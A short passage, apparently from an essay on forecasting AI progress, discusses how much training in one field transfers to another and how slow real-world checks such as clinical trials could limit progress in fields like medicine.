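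The hardest quantity to estimate is how much training in one field helps in another. Xiaomi found that training its models on coding also improved their mathematics, but nobody has measured whether training on either makes a model better at choosing experiments. If transfer is strong, training in fields where results are easy to check will also improve models in other fields, and slow checks will matter mainly where somebody has to confirm a result in the physical world. If transfer is weak, progress in each field will depend on how quickly that field can produce its own data. A forecast for software would then depend mostly on compute and the supply of good tasks, while a forecast for new medicines would depend on the length of animal studies and clinical trials, and hardly at all on the size of the web.
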